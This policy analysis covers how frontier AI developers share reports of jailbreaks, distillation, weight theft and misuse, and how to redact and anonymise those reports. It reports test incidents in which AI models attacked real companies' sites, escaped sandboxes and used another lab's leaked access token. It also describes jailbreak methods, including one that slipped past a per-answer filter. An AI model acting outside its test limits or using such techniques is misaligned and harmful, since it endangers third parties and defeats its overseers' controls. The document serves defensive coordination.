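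Irregular told Axios that it had notified all the relevant labs in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*), so Google probably knew for weeks before the public did. Google had not disclosed the incidents because it did not consider them "misalignment" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test*). It may be right, since Gemini stopped once it recognised a real company, but other developers still needed to know about the open internet connection.

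Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each had a model that attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target, in tests that Irregular ran with unintended internet access. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives Meta's version. Irregular blamed "human oversight" and said it normally checks that its fictional targets do not exist, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Irregular also promised to share information faster. The AI developers were in the same position as airlines that share a supplier, and a warning about Irregular's set-up would have revealed little about anyone's model. The Artifactory flaw could also affect any company that ran the program, and OpenAI reported it to the maker.

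The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 actions outside the limits of its test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes them to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. Two were by GPT-5.6 Sol, which in one case used an access token for the code-sharing site GitHub that another lab's agent had left in public. Neither developer could have reconstructed that episode from its own model's records alone, but the institute could because it was testing both models.

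### Attacks that fit only one model

Some reports would be almost useless to another developer. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested images designed to make models comply with harmful requests. The researchers built their image on a small Qwen model and tried it on two frontier models. GPT-5 failed the test 24% of the time with no attack and 26% with the image. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 30% of the time with no attack and 20% with the image. The researchers attributed the poor result to the large size difference between the models, and lacked the computing power to build the attack on a bigger one. A frontier developer that received the image would have spent time testing it and learned almost nothing about its own weaknesses.

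Attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning can be just as specific. Anthropic describes a lab that sent Claude more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique, to find out which would make it reveal its reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A list of the successful techniques would show a rival where Claude's defences had gaps, but would protect the rival only if its own model had the same gaps. Parts of the list may also be out of date, because Anthropic has changed how Claude handles its reasoning. The rival could get more from a description of the behaviour, in which thousands of different attempts at the same thing are followed by a flood of requests that use whatever worked.

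Anthropic made a similar distinction when it reported the dating apps. It gave Apple and Google the details that concerned their app stores, told the other AI providers how the studio was using their models, and published the web domains and a network address.

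## What do frontier AI developers already share with each other?

Anthropic sent its warnings about the dating apps directly to the companies that could act on them. Developers also publish reports of misuse that any competitor can read. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, compared AI companies' safety practices. It listed at least seven such reports from OpenAI since February 2024, two from Anthropic and one from Google. It found none about Meta's AI models, although Meta regularly reports on misuse of its social networks.

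Attackers can read public reports, so developers have to leave out anything that would help them. Developers can share those details through a private channel. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have had one since March 2025, through the Frontier Model Forum.

### The agreement of March 2025

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its mandate included helping companies share information about AI risks from the start, but the members took twenty months to sign an information-sharing agreement. The Forum spent the last year of that time working out with members' experts and lawyers what to share and what legal protection they needed, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

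The Forum also tried an easier kind of sharing. Anthropic had published several jailbreaks and OpenAI had published its threat reports, so the Forum briefed researchers at the other companies on the main lessons. The two companies gave up little, since they were making the material public anyway.

The agreement is voluntary and covers only the Forum's six members, all of whom have signed it. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, called it a "side agreement" in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which he gave to a US House committee in June. The information members share must fall into one of three categories.

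- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functions. Jailbreaks belong here, and so does data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data to change how it behaves.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might describe a group that is trying to steal weights, or send the network addresses the group uses.
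- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting without human control.

Reports of threats are the closest to what airlines send the Aviation ISAC. Reports of capabilities of concern have no real equivalent there, because they don't depend on anyone attempting an attack. A developer might find in testing that its new model can break into a well-defended network unaided, and warn the others that their next models may soon be able to do the same. That warning would also show rivals how advanced the developer's model is. Unreleased capabilities are among a developer's most sensitive information, so this is probably the hardest category to share.

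The agreement is meant for serious risks to national security and public safety, and much ordinary misuse seems to fall outside it. The fake dating agency in Cambodia, for example, did not attack a model or threaten large-scale harm. A member that wanted to warn the others about it might have to contact them directly, as Anthropic did with the Chinese dating apps.

The Forum chose this narrow scope on purpose, arguing that a short list of topics brings together teams working on the same problems and gives them information they can use. That is reasonable for a new scheme, but it means the Forum handles only some of the reports that a full AI centre would receive.

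### What a recipient may do with a report

The Traffic Light Protocol controls who may read a report, and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement also controls what the reader may do with it. The Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, all of which must serve safety or security.

A recipient may use a report in nine ways. To detect attacks, it may build profiles of attackers and improve the systems that spot unusual behaviour or unauthorised access. To defend itself, it may strengthen its safeguards against known attacks, look for the same weakness in its own systems, and prepare its incident response plans. It may also use the report to design safety tests, train a model to behave more safely, conduct safety research, and write internal safety policies.

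Suppose a member finds 200 prompts that get its model to write working attacks on a web browser, and sends the other members the prompts and the model's answers. A recipient is allowed to try the prompts on its own model, train that model to refuse them, and search its records for users who have sent anything similar. It is not allowed to train its model on the answers to make it a better programmer. The answers could be excellent training material, but using them that way would amount to distilling the sender's model with answers the sender supplied for defense.

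ASIAS, which pools airlines' flight data, also lets members use the data only for safety. But an airline in ASIAS sees only its own results and a group average, so it would have trouble breaking the rule. Forum members seem to exchange the actual material, including collections of jailbreaks. If a recipient's engineers used it for a forbidden purpose, the sender might never find out. The brief does not mention audits or penalties, though a company caught breaking the rules would presumably lose the other members' trust and might face a claim for breach of contract.

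Some knowledge is also hard to confine to one purpose. A researcher who learns that a rival's model can attack browsers may set different priorities. Even a permitted use can bring a commercial advantage, because a developer with a better filter for dangerous requests may be able to release a more capable model sooner.

### Results of the first year

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and improved safety protocols. It said that this had supported members' efforts to make their models more secure.

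The Forum had also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which are requests that could come from either a defender or an attacker. For example, someone who asks how to test whether a server has a particular flaw may own the server or may want to break into it. Answering every such request would help criminals, but a model that refused them all would be useless to security staff. The resources include guidance on how models should respond and datasets for testing whether they do.

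Developers have good reason to work on this together. If some allow more than others, a determined user can go to the most permissive one, much as Zhipu did when it gave up on Anthropic's Fable.

The May brief went a little further than the February update. It said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It didn't describe any of them, and the Forum has not published:

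- how many reports members have sent
- which members sent them
- how long a report takes to reach the others
- which fixes followed.

These gaps make the results very hard to judge. The Forum's statements would be accurate if the six companies exchanged hundreds of reports a month, or if two companies had sent a dozen in total and the other four had each fixed something. Audits revealed how few participants in the US government's automated scheme were contributing, but there is no public audit of the Forum's scheme.

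Keeping individual reports secret is justified, but aggregate figures would reveal much less. The Forum could say, for example, that five of the six members had sent a report in the past year, or that a typical report reached the other members in two days, without helping an attacker or embarrassing any particular member.

In its 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute wrote of the agreement that "details on implementation and use are unclear". The Forum has since published the list of permitted uses, but it is still unclear how members have used each other's reports.

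Information about fixes would be particularly useful, because a company can receive a report and do nothing. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, which he co-wrote, argues that developers listen to outside testers but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for a fix, and do not guarantee that they will act. A developer may take a rival's report more seriously than an outsider's, since the rival has similar models and its own experts. But it may also suspect the rival of exaggerating.

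Two incidents from the summer of 2026 offer indirect evidence of how developers use the Forum. OpenAI said it had shared information with the Forum about the distillation campaign it shut down in July, so at least one member has used the channel for a major attack. Evidence of sharing is weaker for the other incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It involved both cyberattacks and a model acting outside its limits, which the Forum lists as examples of capabilities of concern. Anthropic said it checked its test records because of OpenAI's public disclosure, and did not mention a private warning.

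The agreement was nearly sixteen months old by then. OpenAI may have learned what its models had done only shortly before it told the public. If so, no private channel could have been much faster.

### Co-operation against distillation

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported on 6 April 2026 that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that violates their terms of service. It relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter and called the collaboration rare.

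The companies had already begun to discuss distillation publicly. On 12 February, Google published its account of distillation attempts and OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee about the problem. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of such attempts on 23 February. The Frontier Model Forum issued a brief on "adversarial distillation" the same day, according to its *Publications* list.

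Distillation is not an obvious fit for an agreement about public safety, because a distiller mostly wants a cheaper way to build a competitive product. Meserole argued to Congress that it is a safety problem because training on another model's answers can transfer its capabilities without its safeguards, and if the developer then releases the copy openly, criminals can use it with nothing to stop them. This is plausible, but the companies also have a commercial motive to stop distillation, because a good copy takes customers from the original.

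That motive probably makes distillation easier to share than most attacks. A developer that warns a rival usually gives up some advantage to it. With distillation, both lose business to the same copier, so the developer that gives the warning also gains when its rival blocks the copying. In the earlier worked example, this makes the cost of helping a rival small, and it may even be negative. Co-operation on distillation is therefore weak evidence that the same companies would be as open about an embarrassing jailbreak or a theft of weights.

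The news report named only three of the Forum's six members, and it is not publicly known whether the other three, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, have joined the sharing. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services, so they might see accounts that the developers can't.

It is also not known how much the co-operation has achieved. Alibaba's huge campaign ran after the three companies had started working together, so the co-operation did not end the campaigns. Shared records may have helped Anthropic trace some of Alibaba's traffic, or the arrangement may have been too new to make much difference. In June, Meserole was still asking the government for clearer guidance on what companies may legally tell each other, and said this guidance would be especially valuable for distillation.

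### A common scale for jailbreaks

The Frontier Model Forum's most recent contribution is the jailbreak rating framework that Ferreira covered on 10 November 2026. According to the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, the framework applies only to jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks, and it scores how hard a jailbreak is to discover as well as what an attacker gains, how widely and how easily. Anthropic had earlier published its own draft scale, developed with partners in Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders access to its models.

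Senior staff at every member except Meta, five of the six, provided statements supporting the framework. The Forum is accepting public comments until 21 December and plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If they don't, the scale will be of little use for comparing reports from different companies.

A working scale could help members deal with the many trivial jailbreaks. For instance, they could agree to send each other every jailbreak above a certain rating and no others. The Forum has not announced such a rule. A recipient would also need to know whether the jailbreak works on models other than the one it was found on, which none of the four scores covers.

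### Companies outside the group

The Forum said in February 2026 that it intended to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still "working to expand" the scheme, and was also exploring ways to share with governments. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists no update after that, so it is unclear whether the trial has begun. (Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also have plans for a separate safety standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.)

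The most obvious gap in the group's membership is xAI, which makes the Grok models. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared information about incidents or model failures with others in the industry. While xAI stays outside the group, the members can't see the requests that a distiller sends to Grok. Moonshot, for example, used Grok among other models.

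To join the Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of working on safety, and intends to contribute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. Several companies outside the Forum could probably meet the first requirement. A trial with non-members might let them exchange reports without meeting the other two or paying membership fees, though the Forum has not said what terms it would offer.

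### How the Forum compares with the Aviation ISAC

The table compares what is publicly known about the two bodies.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Aviation ISAC |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 6 AI developers | More than 155 companies |
| Staff | Unknown | Unknown |
| Dues | Members pay fees; amount unknown | Less than a third of the cost of one more security employee; exact amount unknown |
| Anonymous submission | Unknown | Outsiders cannot see who reported what; unknown whether members can hide their names from the centre's analysts |
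| Analysis | Turns shared information into guidance and test data; unknown whether staff check individual reports | Analysts check reports, rate their severity, add other intelligence and recommend countermeasures |
| Speed | Unknown | Daily posts and memos; time from report to warning unknown |
| Links to government | Exploring a way to share with governments; many developers have their own channels to US agencies | Agreement with EUROCONTROL; contacts with the FAA and EASA; staff at two US government centres in 2018 |
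| Public reporting | General statements about results, without counts | Open monthly calls and some surveys; no regular count of reports |

Outsiders know much more about what the Aviation ISAC's analysts do than about similar work at the Frontier Model Forum, although the Aviation ISAC is not very open either. The Forum may have very few people doing this work. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If members' fees made up all of the 2025 figure, each member paid $500,000 on average. That money also has to cover the Forum's work on biology, cybersecurity and safety standards.

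A small staff is less of a problem for the Forum than it would be for the Aviation ISAC. The Forum's members are among the richest companies in the world and have large security teams, so they can analyse a report themselves, which a small airport often can't do. The Forum may only need to give six teams of experts a secure place to exchange files and somebody they all trust to run it.

The two bodies also differ in who oversees them. Southwest's chief security officer chaired the Aviation ISAC's board in 2021. Four of the six board members listed in the Forum's annual report had jobs in policy or public affairs, and none of the six was a chief security officer. The Forum says that the shared information goes to the technical teams who work on the risks. But if the board decides how much to publish about the scheme, most of the people deciding handle their companies' relations with governments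 and the public.

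## What should an AI attack report contain, and what should it leave out?

An airline can block a malicious attachment by its file hash, without having a copy of the file. Developers can't share a jailbreak this way, because an attacker can change a prompt's hash by changing one word. A rival that wants to know whether the jailbreak works on its own model needs something close to the actual prompt, which anyone who steals the report could use in an attack. Another risk is that the report can show a rival the sender's internals.

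### What existing formats lack

A common format for cyber reports is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), which lets one company's software read another's reports. It breaks a report into linked objects. A STIX report on the false Airbus emails could have four:

- an indicator: the sender's domain and the hash of the attachment
- an attack pattern: phishing in the name of a supplier
- a threat actor: the group TA2541
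- a course of action: block the domain and search the mail logs for it.

A recipient can see from the links that the domain is evidence of the phishing and that blocking it is a remedy. The *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0*, from OASIS, the standards body behind the format, also covers sharing confidence levels, sightings by other companies, and data markings, which can carry a Traffic Light Protocol label.

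Attack patterns are easier to compare if everyone takes them from the same catalogue. MITRE, the non-profit that holds the airlines' pooled flight data, maintains one called ATT&CK. *The ATT&CK Specification* matches each technique to a STIX attack pattern and each mitigation to a STIX course of action. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that has its own incident form.

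That form, with 53 fields, is the longest of the twelve that *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares. OpenAI's form on the bug-bounty site Bugcrowd has seven. A long form helps the recipient sort and fix problems faster, but fewer people will finish it.

None of this suits jailbreaks very well. STIX has standard ways to describe files, network addresses and emails, but not prompts, so developers would have to agree on an extension. Most of the twelve forms record which model has the flaw and little else about the model. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product.

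A jailbreak may work once and fail the next time, so a report should give a success rate. It should also include the model's response to the same request without the jailbreak, because otherwise the reader can't tell whether the jailbreak broke a safeguard or the model would have helped anyway. An earlier version of the test described in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) made this comparison by sending each system a plain prompt and the same prompt transformed by a known jailbreak technique.

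### What to share about each kind of event

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that only governments should learn about a model's architecture, training data and training methods. Other developers would receive information about risks, harms and mitigations. This keeps the model's design from rivals, but the information on mitigations includes a "detailed explanation" of alignment techniques, along with steps to prevent misuse and monitoring procedures. Anyone who obtained it would know which safeguards to evade. The paper also acknowledges that the categories overlap, because an alignment technique may count as both a capability and a safety measure.

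They were designing a general reporting scheme. An attack report can be much narrower, as the table suggests.

| Event | What a rival needs in order to act | What exposes the sender's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Class of technique, kind of harmful help obtained, success rate, access route, whether it is already public, a few test cases | How the safeguard works: filter thresholds, hidden instructions, which layer failed |
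| Attempted theft of weights | How the intruders got in, their network addresses and file hashes, any supplier involved, date of first sighting | The security layout: where the weights are, the route to them, which alarms went off and which didn't |
| Distillation | Shared payment methods, proxy services, network addresses, wording patterns, skills targeted, approximate dates | The detection method: thresholds, what the monitoring records, how often it flags honest customers |
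| Misuse | Account identifiers, web domains, summary of the scheme, other companies' models involved | Customer data: names, full conversations, victims' details, and unrelated customers on the same service |

Deciding what to include in a report of a theft is fairly easy. If an intruder got in by persuading a help desk to register a new device, the report should include that, because every rival can use the information the same day. It should leave out the intruder's path from an engineer's laptop to the server with the weights, which would help the next intruder but teach rivals little, since their networks have other layouts.

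Distillation is harder to report, because the pattern that would help a rival find a campaign is often the one the reporting developer used to detect it. Suppose a developer investigates any group of accounts that sends more than 500 near-identical requests a day. If that number leaks, a distiller will send 400. The developer can leave out the number and describe what the accounts had in common, such as a proxy service. The rival must then choose its own threshold, and may ban some honest customers before finding the right one.

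The most useful part of a misuse report is customer data, because a rival can't search for a fraudster without an identifier such as an email address or payment card. The sender can at least leave out the conversations, which may contain victims' private messages, and summarise the scheme in two sentences. The sender should also say how confident it is, since a mistaken report could lock an innocent customer out of several companies' models at once.

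Sexual images of children must not go into any version of the report, because possessing them can be illegal even as evidence. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn people about this. Their form asks about such material at the start and directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead.

### One jailbreak, three versions

In this invented example, users get a developer's model to write attack code through a multi-turn attack, a class of jailbreak in which a series of messages leads the model to an answer it would refuse to give if asked directly. The developer sends its rivals a report the day after it discovers the attack and adds the last row once it has a fix. It publishes a public version later.

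| Field | Internal record | Version for rivals | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Multi-turn attack, with all 14 conversations | Multi-turn attack; three conversations for named testers on request | Multi-turn attack |
| Result | Working code to attack known flaws in web servers, with the code attached | Working code to attack known flaws in web servers | Help with cyberattacks |
| Success rate | 31 of 50 attempts; 0 of 50 for the plain request | More than half of attempts; none for the plain request | Left out |
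| Where it works | Current model through the API; an extra filter stops it in the chat app | Current model through the API | One model |
| Why it worked | The filter scored each answer separately and blocked scores above 0.8; these scored 0.5 to 0.7 | The filter judged each answer separately | Left out |
| Users | Three accounts, with names, payment cards and network addresses | Network addresses | Left out |
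| Dates | First use 2 March, discovery 9 March, fix 16 March | First use 2 March | Fixed in March |
| Fix | The filter now reads whole conversations; 1 of 50 attempts still works | Judge whole conversations; this stops most attempts | Fixed |

The conversations are the most dangerous part of the record, so rivals get only three of the fourteen. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave point out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Three may therefore provide most of the benefit of fourteen, although one of the other eleven might have got past a rival's fix. Sending none would be worse, because the rival would have to reconstruct the attack from the name of its class, and if its imitation failed, it might wrongly conclude that its model was safe.

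Leaving out the attack code makes the report only slightly less useful, because if the jailbreak works on a rival's model, the rival can judge the danger from that model's output. Rounding the success rate reduces the report's usefulness even less, and it stops rivals from gradually building a precise ranking of each other's safeguards.

If the report leaves out the extra filter in the chat app, a rival wouldn't learn that a second layer of protection can stop this attack. But including it would show where the sender is well defended and, by implication, where it isn't.

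The 0.8 threshold is the easiest detail to leave out. It would be valuable to an attacker but almost useless to a rival, whose filter uses different scores. The version for rivals still includes the fact that the filter judged each answer separately. This reveals some of the safeguard's design, but it is probably the most useful sentence in the report, because a rival can immediately check whether its own filter does the same.

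Without names and payment cards, a rival will miss any of the users who have changed their network address, which is easy to do. Rivals need the date of first use to know how far back to search their records. The dates when the developer noticed the attack and fixed it show that each step took a week, which is embarrassing and helps nobody else. The exact number of attempts that still work would encourage attackers to keep trying. Rivals only need to know that the fix is incomplete, so that they don't copy it and rely on it alone.

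Customers and researchers can learn from the public version that a class of attack worked and that the developer responded. A small developer outside the sharing group gets almost nothing to act on. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend a similar approach for outside researchers, who could describe their work in general terms after a fix but would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential.

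Naming only the class of an attack works better if all developers use the same classes. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, is developing a taxonomy that sorts jailbreaks by mechanism. Its priorities include reviewing the taxonomy as new techniques appear while keeping it stable enough for comparisons over time.

### The danger of a shared store

A thief who broke into a shared store, rather than one developer's records, might get working attacks on six companies' models instead of one, with severity grades showing which attacks to try first. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange collections of jailbreaks. According to its *Progress Update*, the Forum also plans to develop and share resources too sensitive to release publicly.

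Longpre and colleagues warn that collecting reports in one place creates a target for attackers who want to use flaws before anyone fixes them. Their reporting tool, FLARE-AI, therefore keeps no central copy. A reporter can create a report, download it, and choose which developers, agencies or databases should receive it.

An AI centre that doesn't hold the reports can't compare them, which is much of what its analysts are for. One compromise would be for the centre to keep the class, grade, dates and indicators of each jailbreak, while the developer that reported it keeps the conversations. Named testers at the other companies could then ask that developer for the conversations. This would be slower, particularly at a weekend, but someone who broke into the centre would get descriptions of the attacks instead of the attacks themselves.

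Old jailbreaks would need protection too, even after a developer has fixed its own model. The developer can't update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and some jailbreaks work on more than one model.

### Whether to wait for a fix

A developer has good reason to keep a jailbreak from the public until it has a fix. If someone posts a powerful jailbreak on social media before then, criminals can use it to extract dangerous information.

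This is a much weaker reason for keeping the jailbreak from rivals. In the invented case, the attackers had it from 2 March. If the developer had told nobody until it had a fix on 16 March, the attackers could have spent a further week trying the jailbreak on other companies' models without those companies knowing about it. Secrecy makes more sense when the developer's own testers find a jailbreak and nobody else appears to know about it, though someone else may find it the next day.

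Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent organisation notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. An embargo would give developers a reasonable time to fix the problem before anything became public. Software security has worked roughly this way for decades. CERT's coordination centre has taken reports of flaws since 1988, and researchers traditionally accepted embargoes of a few months, during which they could still tell other affected companies privately.

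An AI centre could release a report in stages. All members would get the class, the grade and the indicators on the first day, and their testers could then request the conversations. The public would get a general account once every affected developer had a fix or the embargo ran out. Telling more people during the embargo makes a leak more likely, but the first stage would contain little that an attacker could use.

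The embargo needs a deadline because some companies may never respond. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Publishing the prompts would have been reckless however long xAI took, so the centre should release only the general account when the deadline passes. It could also name the company that had not fixed the problem.

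Any delay has little point if the jailbreak is already public. The people who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a jailbreak is public in order to set priorities, but only CERT's and Google's forms include the question.

### How to grade severity

Without a filter, the members of a small centre would have far too much to read. Suppose six developers each record 200 jailbreaks a month and share them all. Each would receive 1,000 reports from the other five. At half an hour per report, sorting them would take each company 500 hours a month, the work of about three full-time employees. If the developers shared only the most serious 2%, sorting would take each company ten hours a month.

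The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that Anthropic published in July 2026 has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on the sum of four scores, which cover the same points as the Forum's framework: what an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

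If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer, it is rated CJS-0 and the grading stops. This would remove most of the trivial reports. Reviewers can raise the final level if the scores seem too low for the danger, for example because a fix will take a long time, but they can't lower it.

Grades can go out of date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. When no other tool could find the flaw, a jailbreak that let a model find it would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. A centre would therefore have to date its grades and review them occasionally. Sharing can also raise a grade, because a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, and that score would rise if the centre's copy leaked.

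The scale followed a dispute that showed why developers and governments need one. In June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Anthropic's new Fable 5 model and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this "an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak". *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts how the Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. An agreed grade might not have changed the decision, but it would have given both sides something more precise to argue about than whether a jailbreak existed.

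0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug-bounty programme, has a score that reflects how many companies' models are vulnerable, which neither this scale nor the Forum's covers. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates a jailbreak from 0 to 10, partly on the share of developers and models it affects. The sender may not know that share at first, but each recipient could test the jailbreak and send back the result, much as an airline reports a sighting of a malicious domain. A jailbreak that worked on models from four of the six members would then move up the list.

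Senders also have an incentive to play down their own failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade jailbreaks by private rules, so a jailbreak that one company grades as most severe may hardly interest another. A centre's analysts, or testers at a second member, could check the sender's grade before the report goes out. Anthropic's scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so they would need expertise beyond computer security to grade other kinds.

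### Few reports or many near misses?

The Frontier Model Forum favours a narrow scheme. It warns that a vague mandate can leave members with too much "low-value noise", meaning information without context, priority or clear relevance to their decisions. A vague mandate can also keep reports from the people who most need them, because nobody is assigned to receive them. Members that keep getting useless reports will eventually stop reading them, or stop sending their own.

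The case for sharing near misses is that an event can look trivial until someone compares it with others. Examples are the near miss before the crash of TWA Flight 514 and a distiller's accounts spread over several providers. Kolt and colleagues include near misses in the information developers should give each other. The Frontier Model Forum also wants voluntary channels to handle near misses below the mandatory reporting threshold, so the disagreement is mainly about how many to share.

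What a report should contain probably depends on the kind of event. The Forum's argument is strong for jailbreaks, because there are a great many of them, most may not work on a given rival's model, and every detailed report adds to a dangerous collection. A failed jailbreak is rarely worth other developers' time unless it belongs to a new class or nearly led to something catastrophic.

It is weaker for attempted intrusions and suspicious accounts. These reports consist mostly of indicators, which computers can compare without anyone reading them, and a stolen list of attackers' network addresses would be of little use in an attack. A short form would keep the effort down. FLARE-AI requires six fields and offers up to 30, so a developer could fill in six for a blocked login and add the rest for a serious attack. The centre's analysts would write to members only when several reports matched,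 and would include the explanation that recipients of the US government's automated feed found missing.

A developer that reports every blocked login will gradually reveal which attacks it notices. It can limit this by reporting the traces attackers leave without saying which of its defences caught the attacks.

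## Can a report stay anonymous when few companies could have written it?

An intrusion report sent to the Aviation ISAC could have come from any of dozens of airlines, but a developer's report sent through the Frontier Model Forum could have come from only six companies. Carefully choosing which fields to delete doesn't increase that number.

If a recipient knows only that another member sent a report, its chance of guessing which one is 1 in 94 in a centre with 95 members, and lower in the larger Aviation ISAC. Among six members, the chance is 1 in 5, or 1 in 2 if the report describes a safeguard that only two of the other five use. Recipients can also identify the sender by elimination if all five truthfully tell each other that they didn't send the report.

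Weaker clues can also identify a sender when combined. Suppose each clue, such as a familiar phrase, is three times as likely to appear in a report from the true sender as in one from any other member. With k independent clues and n possible senders, the chance that the recipient's main suspect is the sender is 3^k/(3^k + n − 1).

| Clues pointing to the sender | 5 possible senders | 94 possible senders |
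|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 43% | 3% |
| 2 | 69% | 9% |
| 3 | 87% | 23% |

An AI developer with three such clues could be fairly sure which rival had sent the report, while an airline with equally good clues would probably still guess wrong.

### What gives the sender away

Dates can easily reveal who sent a report. If Anthropic had reported anonymously that MiniMax switched to a new model within a day of the model's release, anyone who remembered which company had released a model that day could have identified the sender. Similarly, if one developer's service fails publicly on Tuesday and a report on Thursday describes an attack that overloaded a model, most readers will know who sent it.

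Including a jailbreak as a test case makes a report more useful, but it can reveal even more about who sent it, because rivals can buy access to each other's models and try it. Suppose the sender has not yet fixed the flaw, and the jailbreak has a 30% chance of working on each of the other four candidates' models, which is within the range of the replay experiments. On average, it will work on the sender's model and 1.2 others, and there is a 24% chance that it will work on the sender's model alone.

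Language models have made it much cheaper to identify people from what they write. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After their names and other direct identifiers were removed, an AI agent with web search correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These people had not tried to hide, so they were easier to find than most anonymous users. But the agent had to search the whole internet, while a member of a small AI centre would have only five names to consider.

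The method relied more on what people wrote about than on how they wrote. In a separate test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' film comments into two profiles and tried to match them. At the same 90% precision, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both profiles and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. The experiments concerned people, not companies, but a developer probably also becomes easier to recognise as it sends more reports. A centre should at least give every report a new reference number, so that nobody can link one sender's reports through a shared pseudonym.

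Style alone seems a weaker clue. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, measured features such as sentence length and punctuation in news articles and gave the results to a language model. When asked whether a particular journalist had written an article, the model scored 0.645 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even with ten samples of the journalist's work. The study used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, so a current model might do better.

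### Disguises and their limits

A neutral analyst can rewrite every report in the same plain style. Zhang and Zhang found that rewriting works better when it targets the features that identify the author, so a centre could run an identification tool on its own drafts before sending them out. But the analyst can't change the facts, and if a report mentions a filter that only two companies use, readers can still narrow the likely source to those two. The analyst also knows who sent the report, and anyone who gets into the centre's files can find out, unless the centre destroys the link between report and sender, as NASA does.

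Sending reports in batches hides their timing. If the centre sends out all its reports on Fridays, recipients can't use the arrival date to connect one to an outage on Tuesday. But in a week with a single report, the batch hides little else, and the delay can make a warning useless. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) argues for comparing data quickly, citing an analysis by the security company Risk Analytics in which 75% of attacks on institutions spread to a second institution within a day, and over 40% within an hour. Delay is more acceptable for a general lesson about safeguards than for a list of network addresses.

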